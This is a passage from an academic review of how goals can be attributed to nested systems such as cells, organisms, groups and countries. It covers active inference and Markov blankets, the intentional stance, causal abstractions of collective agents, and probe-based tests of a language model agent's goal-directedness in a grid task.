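A broader objection is that no experiment could show a claim about agency to be false. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept this of much existing work. They argue that anyone who calls a system an agent should specify the organisation, interventions and conditions for survival that would count for or against the claim. They also propose a provisional list of signs to test for. The list is a research programme, so it answers the objection only if the tests turn out to distinguish agents from other systems.

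Okasha also raises the possibility that people project goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that humans tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none, and scientists may share the habit. A tadpole's development, a salamander's regrowth of a leg and a salmon's return to its stream all seem to aim at something, but understanding how one of them works doesn't help us understand the others, so we may group them together only because they seem similar to us.

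The planarian experiments are partial evidence against the view that a system's goals depend on who is observing it. Durant and colleagues changed a physical state of the worm, which changed the body it would build after later injuries, and this effect is the same however anyone sees the worm. Whether to call that body the worm's goal remains open, because a chemist could describe the same change as a switch between two stable states.

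## Goals as predictions in nested free-energy systems

A system that keeps returning to the same few states behaves as if it predicted those states and acted to make the prediction come true. The neuroscientist Karl Friston built a mathematical framework, the free energy principle, around this comparison. In this framework, a goal is a prediction that a system keeps even when the prediction is wrong. A lizard that predicts a warm body and finds itself cold keeps the prediction and moves into the sun. Active inference is the part of the framework that covers perception, learning and action.

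### Inside, outside and the blanket between them

The principle divides the world into four kinds of state, according to what can directly affect what. For a cell, they might be:

- External states, such as the chemicals in the surrounding fluid.
- Sensory states, such as the activity of receptors on the cell's surface. External states affect them and they affect the inside of the cell, but the inside does not affect them.
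- Internal states, such as which genes are switched on.
- Active states, such as the release of signalling molecules. Internal states affect them and they affect the outside, but the outside does not affect them directly.

The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket. If μ stands for the internal states, ψ for the external states and *b* for the blanket states, then *p*(μ, ψ | *b*) = *p*(μ | *b*) *p*(ψ | *b*). Someone who knows the blanket states therefore learns nothing more about the internal states by also looking at the external states.

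Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for reasoning about networks of uncertain causes. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts one of his examples, in which a burglar or a neighbour's cat can set off a motion-sensitive alarm. Seeing the cat makes it more likely that the alarm went off. But if you already know that something moved, learning that it was the cat doesn't change how likely it is that the alarm went off.

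In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that blankets form wherever forces act only over short distances, because distant things can then affect each other only through whatever lies between them. He offered what he called a heuristic proof that if a system with a blanket keeps revisiting its usual states, its internal states will appear to minimise a quantity called free energy.

### Free energy

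Variational free energy measures how badly a system's beliefs and observations fit its model of the world. It shares its name and some of its mathematics with a quantity in thermodynamics. Let *o* be an observation and *s* the hidden state of the world that caused it. The system's generative model, *p*, gives the probability of each hidden state and of the observations it would produce. The system's current belief about the hidden state is *q*. The free energy is then

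*F* = *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*).

The term −ln *p*(*o*) is the surprise, which is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the one Bayes's rule would give. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than the surprise. Calculating surprise directly is often impractical because it requires a sum over every possible cause of the observation, but a system can calculate free energy from its belief and its model.

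*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a spider that can detect a fly only through vibrations in its web. Suppose that in the spider's model there is a fly in the web 20% of the time, and the web shakes 90% of the time if there is a fly and 10% of the time if there isn't. The probability that the web shakes is then 0.26, so when it does, the surprise is 1.35. By Bayes's rule, the chance of a fly is now 69%. If the spider still puts it at 20%, the divergence between the two beliefs is 0.52 and the free energy is 1.86. If the spider changes its belief to 69%, the divergence disappears and the free energy falls to 1.35.

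Perception can lower free energy only to the level of the surprise. To lower it further, the spider has to act so that it observes something more probable under its model. The spider doesn't need to know any mathematics to do this. Kirchhoff and colleagues stress that an organism can be a model without containing one. A fish's body, for example, reflects the way water flows.

### Log probability as utility

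In active inference, the goal is the preference prior, the part of the model that gives each possible observation a probability. Waade, Olesen and colleagues explain in *As One and Many* (2025) that this prior usually cannot change. The system therefore cannot reduce its surprise by lowering its expectations and has to act to meet them.

Suppose the lizard can be warm, cold or overheated, and can either stay under a bush or climb onto a rock in full sun.

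| Outcome | Prior probability | Log probability | Chance under the bush | Chance on the rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.90 | −0.11 | 60% | 70% |
| Cold | 0.09 | −2.41 | 40% | 0% |
| Overheated | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0% | 30% |
| Average log probability | | | −1.03 | −1.46 |

The lizard stays under the bush because the average log probability is higher there. The rock offers a better chance of being warm, but overheating is much more surprising than being cold. An economist would describe the same choice by giving being warm, cold and overheated utilities of −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61, respectively.

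Conversely, any utility function over a finite list of outcomes can be turned into a preference prior by making each outcome's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. So when there is nothing to learn, active inference is utility theory in different terms.

Active inference differs from ordinary utility theory when the world is uncertain. A system that plans by active inference chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy, meaning the highest sum of the average log probability its goal assigns to the outcomes and the amount it expects to learn. A lizard unsure how hot a rock is might touch it just to find out. Doubling every utility doesn't change which action is best in ordinary utility theory, but here it gives the goal more weight relative to learning.

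A preference prior passes the prediction test if the observer specifies it in advance, as the one in the table does by ruling out climbing onto the rock. But researchers also describe preferences in a much less testable way. Waade and colleagues write that preferred states are in general the states characteristic of the system, and *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* identifies an organism's high-probability states with those typical of its kind. If the observer infers the prior from what the system usually does, then even a marble counts as preferring the bottom of its bowl. This reading also has trouble with rare achievements, since someone can train for years to run one marathon and spend only a few hours running it.

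### Blankets made of blankets

The definition of a Markov blanket doesn't depend on size or material, so it can apply to a cell, with its receptors and secretions, or to an organism, with its sense organs and muscles. Each cell inside the organism still has its own blanket. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that living systems consist of "Markov blankets of Markov blankets", from the parts of a cell up to organisms and their surroundings. At each level, the parts tend both to join into a larger whole and to preserve their own boundaries.

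This makes the account a strong candidate under the same-type test. A cell, an organism and a society would each have the four kinds of state and a model with a preference prior, and the step from one level to the next could be repeated. The account also defines a part as whatever has a blanket, while reward and utility functions apply at every level but don't specify what counts as a part.

But the parts' goals may play no role at the next level up. According to *Answering Schrödinger's question*, changes that are purposeful at one scale become fast random fluctuations at the next. A cell's pursuit of food would then be part of the background noise to the organism's slower behaviour. That makes it easier to describe the organism without describing every cell, but harder to infer its goal from the cells' goals.

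Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) used simulations in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* to test whether Markov blankets could assemble into larger ones. They started with 16 identical cells that could move and release chemical signals. Each cell was built to expect that it would be one of three types, internal, active or sensory, and would sense the signals appropriate to that type. For example, an internal cell should exchange signals with active cells but not with sensory ones. A cell did not know its own type, where it belonged or how many cells of each type there should be.

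As the cells moved to reduce their prediction errors, one internal cell ended up in the centre, surrounded by active cells, with sensory cells on the outside. Changing the starting positions did not affect this pattern, but small changes to the cells' expectations or mobility altered it and could produce more than one internal cell.

Palacios and colleagues then simulated 16 groups of 16 cells. To save computing time, they modelled the cells of only one group and assumed the others behaved the same way on average. The groups arranged themselves into the same kind of pattern, with internal groups enclosed by active and sensory ones. The group they modelled in full became an active group, and its cells gradually came to agree on this, although some remained uncertain until the last step.

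The simulation passes the downward test, because each cell pursued only its own predictions and together the cells built the larger structure. But Palacios and colleagues had given every cell expectations about both levels, and a group's role was the average of its cells' beliefs about that role. They describe these expectations as "carefully crafted" and assume that natural selection would supply them in real organisms. The result therefore shows how cells can carry out a plan for the whole once they share it, but not how cells with only their own small goals would come to have such a plan.

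*A Variational Approach to Scripts* reviews work with the same limitation, in which groups form target patterns provided all their members have the same generative model, with the same parameters. The state that minimises the group's free energy then also minimises each member's. Such a group resembles Watson's network of four cells, in which the same arrangement suits every cell.

### Working out a group's model

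Waade and colleagues asked how the model of a group depends on the models of its members. They knew of almost no earlier study that had answered this, because a researcher can write down the members' models without knowing the group's. So they treated the group like a person in a psychology experiment and estimated its model from its behaviour.

The group chose between three options, of which one produced a desired outcome 80% of the time and the others 20%. The group had 4, 8, 16 or 100 members. One component copied each outcome to the members, and each member used active inference to vote for an option. Another component then picked an option with a probability equal to that option's share of the votes. These two components formed the group's blanket, which the researchers built by hand.

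They estimated one property of the group, its action precision, which is how reliably an agent chooses the option it considers best. An agent with a precision of zero chooses at random. The method was good at recovering known values between 0 and 1. Above 1, behaviour became so regular that different values produced almost the same choices.

| What the researchers changed | Precision of the group |
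|---|---|
| Nothing: all members were identical | The same as that of each member |
| Members had different precisions | Rose with the members' average, but less steeply |
| The option with the most votes always won | Much higher, especially in large groups |
| Members wanted different outcomes | Much lower |

Waade and colleagues expected the result for identical members, since a vote among copies of one agent should behave like that agent. The effect of majority voting is more informative because the members were of the same kind as before, so the increase came from how the group was organised. A large majority vote averages out individual mistakes. For this one property, the parts and their organisation seem to determine the whole, as the upward test requires.

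But the study did not estimate the group's preferences, and the last row of the table shows why that would be difficult. Suppose half the members want the outcome that the first option usually produces, and the other half want the opposite outcome and split their votes equally between the other two options. The group then chooses the first option half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. From outside, it looks like a single agent that wants the outcome the first option usually produces but often makes mistakes. Similarly, Waade and colleagues point out that an agent with no preferences behaves just like one with very low precision. Two observers could therefore agree about all of a group's choices but disagree about whether it has a weak goal, no goal or members in conflict.

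### Two cells that expect to divide

The two-cell organism shows what happens when parts minimise free energy but have different priors. Suppose each cell's preference prior is derived from its payoffs using the same translation as before. Each cell then assigns the highest probability, about 58%, to dividing while the other holds. It assigns about 35% to both cells holding and 5% to both dividing. The table shows how surprising each outcome is to the cells.

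| The two cells | Surprise to each cell | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 1.05 and 1.05 | 2.1 |
| One divides | 0.55 for the one that divides, 3.55 for the other | 4.1 |
| Both divide | 3.05 and 3.05 | 6.1 |

As with the payoffs, each cell does better by dividing, but total surprise is highest when both divide, so the cells do not minimise the total by each minimising their own surprise. Waade and colleagues note that a group's joint free energy is the sum of its members' free energies, but that nobody knows whether this sum matches the free energy under a model of the group itself.

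A defender could say that the organism has a different prior and expects poor health, but this would make its behaviour unsurprising only because the observer chose the prior to fit it. A better solution is to give both cells a prior expectation that the organism will be healthy. If that prior were strong enough, they would hold, as they did when each received all of the organism's health, V, as its reward. But active inference does not explain why a cell that gains by dividing would keep such a prior.

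### Blankets in models and boundaries in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues object to inferring physical boundaries from statistics. They use "Pearl blanket" for a set of variables that helps a scientist make inferences, and "Friston blanket" for a supposed boundary between an agent and its environment. In the alarm example, movement is a Pearl blanket between the cat and the alarm, but it is not the cat's physical boundary. They accept that one can study systems as having real boundaries and making inferences across them, but argue that this requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

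Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings. Similarly, 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, as it is among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. He adds that the free energy principle is physics rather than metaphysics. He treats scientific models as useful fictions, so he sees a blanket as a model of a boundary, and researchers can test and improve that model.

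Ramstead's reply defends the mathematics but treats the blanket as a modelling tool. Finding such a blanket around a society doesn't establish that the society is an agent, and the account needs it to. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) goes further and places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". Others doubt that either programme can succeed. *There is no "inference within a model"* argues that the instrumentalist version is not viable, while *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) finds value in the distinction but argues that modelling choices can be part of an explanation.

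A more practical difficulty for nested systems is that someone has to choose the variables first. Spector and Graham (2022) point out that the principle does not identify which large-scale or small-scale variables to use. One researcher could describe a body by its cells' voltages and another by its organs' chemistry, and they might draw different blankets. The environment also matters. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines types of object by how their blankets behave over time and notes that these types are therefore specific to an environment. A cell could then count as one type of object in a body and another in a dish.

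### Whether blankets form at all

Other critics question the derivation. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai published a technical critique of parts of it in 2021, and later work has focused on whether living systems have the blankets it requires. In a network of causes without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects, so one can find it from the connections alone. The original theory assumed that something similar holds whenever the inside and outside of a system are not directly connected. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) challenges this assumption using two standard models of systems that, like living things, are not in equilibrium.

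Loops create a difficulty because they allow the past to matter. Suppose a lizard lies on a rock through a hot hour, and then a breeze cools its skin. Its body and the rock are both still warm from that hour, but no one could tell this from the skin's temperature. Someone who knows only that temperature can still learn about the body by touching the rock, so the skin's current state is not a Markov blanket.

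*On Bayesian mechanics* defends the theory with the sparse coupling conjecture, which holds that a random system has a blanket if it is large enough and each of its parts interacts with few others. Proofs exist for approximate or weakened versions, in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. Newer versions of the theory also describe whole paths through time instead of a steady state. The proofs make blankets more plausible for a body of trillions of cells than for a small group, but if nearly every large system has a blanket, blankets do little to identify which systems have goals.

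### Pendulums and planners

Kirchhoff and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. The clocks gradually synchronise because each moves the beam slightly. The beam is a Markov blanket between them, and each clock's motion carries information about the other, so each can count as a model of its neighbour. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience* claims more generally that any physical thing looks as if it infers the properties of its environment.

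Kirchhoff and colleagues call what the clocks do "mere active inference". They reserve "adaptive active inference" for systems that can choose between actions by comparing their likely results. An animal that cannot swim avoids a riverbank because its model includes what would happen if it fell in. A pendulum has no such model and responds only to its present circumstances.

This distinction excludes the clocks and the marble, but it makes the same-type test harder to pass. The cells that Palacios and colleagues simulated reduced their current prediction errors without comparing future courses of action, so the distinction seems to exclude them too, as it does the pendulums. A whole that plans could then consist of parts that do not, and the parts would lack what makes the whole goal-directed. If having a goal does not require planning, the clocks again count as having goals.

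### Conflict inside one blanket

Active inference can describe rivals that are separate agents. Waade and colleagues mention work on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player treats the other as part of its environment. Active inference is much less useful when the rivals are parts of one agent, because the usual method for combining conflicting predictions assumes that the parts cooperate. This method averages the predictions, giving more weight to those with greater precision, or confidence.

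Suppose one part of an animal predicts that it will be at a food source and another predicts that it will be at a pool 9 metres away. If the two predictions are equally precise, their precision-weighted average puts the animal 4.5 metres from each, where it can neither eat nor drink. If the second prediction becomes eight times as precise as the first, the average moves to 1 metre from the pool. Parts with their own interests would therefore each benefit from exaggerating their confidence. A theory of conflict within an agent would have to explain what prevents this exaggeration, or predict what happens if nothing does.

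This gap is less of a problem for a brain whose parts have no interests of their own than for an organism whose cells can multiply in ways that harm it. Waade and colleagues suggest extending their simulations to members that compete or send false information, which may close the gap. But in a nested system, the same two cells are rivals when each is treated as a system with its own Markov blanket, and cooperating parts when both are treated as inside the organism's blanket. We can describe them both ways and still not know which description will predict whether they divide.

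## Goals as part of an observer's model

When two descriptions of the same cells put the goals in different places, we can ask which one better helps us predict what the cells will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued more generally that we are justified in treating a system as having a goal when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system such as a chess computer. From the physical stance, one predicts its next move from the currents in its circuits. From the design stance, one predicts it from what the program's instructions are meant to do. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win. One then looks for the best move on the board and expects the computer to make it. The intentional stance is usually the only practical one for an opponent.

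An observer who takes the intentional stance towards any system works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

An observer can take this stance towards several levels at once. For example, they can say that a country wants lower tariffs and that its ministers want to be re-elected. Both ascriptions are correct if both predict behaviour well, so the observer doesn't have to choose one as the real goal. The view therefore suits nested systems better than accounts that require anything with goals to have a genome or a self-maintaining body.

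### Goals that fit anything

An observer can always find some goal that fits, because every choice maximises a utility function that gives every outcome a score of 0. Ascribing this goal is never false, but only because it is consistent with any behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that any part of a model counts as an agent with this utility function.

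Excluding constant functions is not enough. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system purely by how its outputs depend on its inputs. They prove that a system's behaviour is deterministic if and only if it is the unique best behaviour for some environment and some success condition. For example, a clock that strikes on the hour is the unique best solution to the problem of striking on the hour. They therefore question whether optimality for some task can, in principle, separate agents from non-agents.

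*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a way around this problem. The observer decides in advance which outcomes the utility function may score, and excludes the system's own actions. A goal then counts only to the extent that it predicts those actions better than random guessing.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer who guesses at random gives each move a probability of 0.5, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but pursues it imperfectly can predict a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probabilities this observer gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, while one that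 moves at random scores 0, as does any system that cannot affect whether it gets the cheese.

When a goal is easier to reach, reaching it is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. For this reason, the best policy's score fell when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a simulated grid from one square to as many as four.

The measure can still assign a system the wrong goal. In the two-cell organism, a cell that always divides gets the top score of 0.69 for the goal of minimizing the organism's health, V, because dividing always lowers V. But the cell divides because it gains 3 by doing so and loses only 2.5 from its share of the damage. If the gain fell to 2, the cell would hold, whereas a cell trying to minimize V would still divide. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances in this way may separate true goals from spurious ones, which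 predict behavior well only in the conditions the observer saw.

### Causal games and abstractions

Jørgensen and colleagues include such changes in their definition of a collective agent, a group whose joint behaviour can be predicted well by treating the group as one goal-directed system. They start from a causal game, a diagram that shows who makes each decision, what it affects and what each agent cares about.

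In a causal game for the two-cell organism, the variables are the two cells' actions, the health V and the cells' payoffs. Every variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. For V, the rule is that each division lowers V by 5 points. For a cell's action, it is the cell's policy. An intervention changes a mechanism, for instance by lowering the gain from dividing.

A policy counts as an agent's, for a given utility function, if it maximises expected utility under every setting of the other mechanisms. The agent is non-trivial if its behaviour differs between at least two of those settings. This condition excludes a system that behaves the same way in every setting, but still allows a constant utility function for a system whose behaviour varies, so an observer has to reject constant functions separately.

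An abstraction connects this detailed model to a simpler one. It specifies

- which low-level variables correspond to each high-level variable, and which ones the simpler model leaves out;
- how to translate the values of the low-level variables into high-level values;
- how to translate low-level interventions into high-level ones.

Changing a low-level mechanism and translating the result must give the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as translating the change first and then running the high-level model. The high-level model must also be right when nobody intervenes. An abstraction is strong if every possible change to the high-level mechanisms corresponds to some low-level change.

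A group of parts is a collective agent if a valid abstraction represents the group as one agent. An observer can use the same procedure to treat that agent as a part of something larger, so the account passes the same-type test.

### What the two cells maximise together

The example of the two cells shows why a goal must still predict a system's behavior after someone intervenes on it. The table compares what the cells do with what we would expect under each of three possible goals for the pair.

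| Gain from dividing | What the cells do | Highest health | Highest pond stock | Half of health plus the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for each cell | Both divide | Both hold | Both divide | Both divide |
| 2 for each cell | Both hold | Both hold | Both divide | Both hold |
| 3 for A, 2 for B | Only A divides | Both hold | Both divide | Only A divides |

The goal of a high pond stock is right in the original example but fails as soon as the gain changes. The goal of health is right only when neither cell has a reason to divide. The last goal, which adds half of V to whatever the cells gain by dividing, is right every time. When a cell switches, this combined score changes by the same amount as the cell's own payoff, because that payoff is also half of V plus anything the cell gains by dividing. A cell that selfishly maximizes its own payoff therefore also raises the combined score as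 much as it can.

By this standard the organism does have a goal, although a strange one, since pursuing it can leave both cells worse off. The goal differs from the equally weighted sum of the cells' payoffs, which Harsanyi's theorem would suggest. That sum counts health in full and wrongly predicts that both cells hold in the first row. The observer's account can describe an organism in conflict with itself because it requires only that a goal predict behaviour, not that it benefit the parts.

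Any weight on health between 0.4 and 0.6 fits the three rows as well as a half does. Trying gains closer to 2.5 would narrow the range, so observers who can intervene freely should come to agree about this trade-off. The account comes closer to passing the upward test here than the accounts based on rewards or utilities did. It helps less with the downward test, because describing the cells as a single agent doesn't give anyone a way to change what they want.

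Parts that share a goal may still fail to form a collective agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if they both choose 1, both get 1 point if they both choose 0, and neither gets anything if they differ. Each does best by matching the other, so they may settle on either number. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1, so it is not a valid abstraction of a pair that can get stuck on 0. If only the agents' reasoning changes, so that each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, both pick 1 and the pair is a collective agent.

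### An actor and a critic

In some learning programs, a critic predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and an actor chooses an action. *Discovering Agents* (2022) models each as an agent with its own utility. The actor's utility is highest when it chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, whether or not the prediction is accurate, and the critic's is highest when its predictions match the actual rewards.

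Neither component is trying to get reward, but the program as a whole seems to be. This puzzled researchers who use diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. The action affects the state of the world, which affects the reward, yet a standard test for single-agent diagrams implies that neither component has an incentive to influence that state. *Discovering Agents* suggested that a coarser diagram with only one agent might also be suitable, and Jørgensen and colleagues gave the argument for it.

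Suppose the actor can push a lever left or right. Pushing left opens a hatch 20% of the time and pushing right opens it 70% of the time. Food arrives 90% of the time if the hatch is open and 10% of the time if it is closed. An accurate critic predicts food with probability 0.26 for left and 0.66 for right, so the actor pushes right. If someone rewires the machine to swap the two food probabilities, the predictions become 0.74 for left and 0.34 for right, and the actor switches to left.

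An observer could have predicted both choices by assuming a single agent that wants food. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this works in general for a program that makes one decision. Their simple model keeps the action, state and reward but leaves out the critic. It is a strong abstraction of the full model, and its one agent maximises reward.

The proof depends on the critic being accurate. The simple model has no variable for the critic, so it can't represent damage to the critic. If someone made the critic overrate pushing left, the actor would push left and the program would get less food than it could. The actor and critic together therefore have the goal of reward with respect to changes in the world, but not every change in their own parts. A similar limit would apply to an organism whose cells fall ill.

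### Ruling out a higher-level agent

Observers would also like to know when a group cannot be an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. A high-level variable in a strong abstraction is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The low-level mechanisms behind it are independent, meaning that each follows one fixed rule whatever the other mechanisms are.
- The translation of its inputs loses no information, so different low-level inputs always remain different at the high level.

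Because the abstraction is strong, any two high-level situations correspond to low-level situations that someone could bring about. The parts follow the same rules in both, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The abstraction preserves all information about the inputs, so the whole also responds the same way in both. But a non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least two situations, so the whole cannot be one.

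Ten thermostats that each switch on a heater below 15°C cannot together form a non-trivial agent. They respond to the temperature, but if someone rewired the heaters to cool the building, the thermostats would still switch them on below 15°C.

The condition on inputs matters because a coarse record can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose thermostats turn the heating on below 15°C, but an observer records only whether each room is above or below 20°C. In a mild autumn, most rooms below 20°C are above 15°C, so their heating is usually off. In a hard winter, most are below 15°C, so it is usually on. The thermostats seem to have changed their response to cold rooms, although their rule is the same.

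The result implies that a whole can adapt only if some part of it does, provided the observer records the inputs in full. Jørgensen and colleagues call the result a first example and say a more complete theory of when agents emerge is still needed.

### Five countries and their voters

Exact abstractions will be rare outside small examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated a case in which the fit could be approximate. Five countries with 1,000 citizens between them each vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is their country's pollution, *Q* is the total for all five countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. A citizen benefits from pollution at home up to a point and suffers from the total. The researchers then lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

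The high-level model replaces each country's citizens with a single agent whose utility is *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². When no country can gain by changing only its own pollution, each country pollutes by

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

The researchers estimated *D*/*B* separately and trained a neural network to work out *A*/*B* for each country from the changes to the citizens' preferences. They then tested the predictions on 500 new sets of changes, under three voting rules:

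- In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility.
- In median voting, the country adopts the middle vote.
- Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the whole country.

The table gives the mean absolute error in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution that occurs when nobody's preferences change. For the random dictator, this prediction is an average over many draws.

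| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first result was certain in advance because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a country's utility. Under this rule each country is exactly an agent, and the small error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median voting result is more informative because the rule doesn't guarantee a good fit, yet treating countries as agents removed 89% of the baseline error.

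Countries that pick a dictator at random may still have goals, even though the model fails for them. In any one vote, the country does exactly what its dictator wants, and an observer who knew the dictators' preferences could calculate the pollution from the same formula. The model fails because the goal changes with every draw. More generally, a poor fit could mean that a country has a goal of some other form, because Jørgensen and colleagues chose the form of the countries' utility function. They also assumed that changing the citizens' preferences affects *A*/*B* but not *D*/*B*, and they know this assumption to be true only for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting.

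A good fit is not conclusive either. For any set of pollution levels, some choice of *A*/*B* for each country makes the formula give exactly those levels, and the network could choose new values for every set of changes. A voting rule might therefore do well just because its results depend on citizens' preferences in a regular way that a network can learn. A stricter test would be to fix each country's goal from one set of cases and check whether it predicts the country's response to something new, such as a change in another country's voting rule. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism.

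### Choosing a frame

The observer chooses the variables before applying any of these tests, and that choice can decide the result. Nagel's marble in a bowl with a single dip is an example. If the model includes the slope under the marble, the marble follows one fixed rule, to roll downhill, so it is not a non-trivial agent. If the model includes only the marble's resting place and the height of each point of the bowl, the marble is a non-trivial agent that minimises its height. Whenever someone reshapes the bowl, its resting place moves to the new lowest point.

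Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on such choices. They take agency to have four requirements and argue that an observer must make a separate commitment to apply each of them:

- A boundary. A stick in someone's hand may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- A source of action. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the model includes.
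- A goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C, so the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- Adaptation. A fixed rule that gives different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work. The argument is persuasive within those limits, and the marble example supports it. It also suits nested systems, because moving the boundary outwards from a cell to its organism changes the frame.

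A quantity can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger may be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground, and both are facts. Physics has rules for converting speeds from one frame to another. An abstraction that connects a model of two cells to a model of one organism does something similar for goals. But observers have no comparable rule for choosing which frame to start from. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle, which would make the choice of frame subject to Dennett's criterion again.

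### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, so it cannot reveal an objective property of the system.

One objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something to eat later or relief from hunger. Experiments can separate some of these. If the mouse ignores the cheese after a full meal, relief from hunger becomes a more likely goal. But some descriptions will always remain untested, so behaviour can narrow the list of possible goals without reducing it to one.

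Another objection is that systems influence each other. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious problem for nested systems, whose parts interact constantly. Abstraction helps where it is available, because an observer who can treat a country as one agent does not need to calculate how every citizen responds to every other.

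Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside a system, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal and part of the goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its raw internal settings. The classifier did no better than chance.

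That experiment is weak evidence about goals because the networks only sorted data points into groups and pursued nothing over time. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used may have caused the failure, although they tried two kinds. A different method, such as examining how the networks processed particular inputs internally, might have found the difference.

They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They therefore disagree less than it first seems with MacDermott and colleagues, who also describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides and warn that a low score does not show that a system lacks a goal.

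### Looking inside as well

Observers can test an attributed goal more strictly by combining evidence from the system's behaviour with evidence from inside it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes one such test, which does not compare predictions. The observer describes a problem in which some facts are hidden, then checks whether the system's internal states change as beliefs about those facts should, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. Whether the system passes for a particular problem does not depend on who the observer is. But as McGregor and colleagues stress, the same system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

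Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in an experiment (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

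The model's behaviour left some doubt about its goal. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Mistakes are hard to interpret from outside, because the model may have some other goal or may only have misread the map.

To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but it was less accurate with walls. The researchers then found the best move on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the reconstructed one. Many of its mistakes therefore look like sensible steps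 towards the goal, based on an imprecise map of the grid.

The figure needs caution because an inaccurate map will sometimes make a wrong move look right by chance. Across all moves, the reconstructed map also matched the model's choices slightly less often than the true map did. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several likely positions, the reconstructed map accounted for more of the moves than the true map did, although allowing more positions also makes a match easier.

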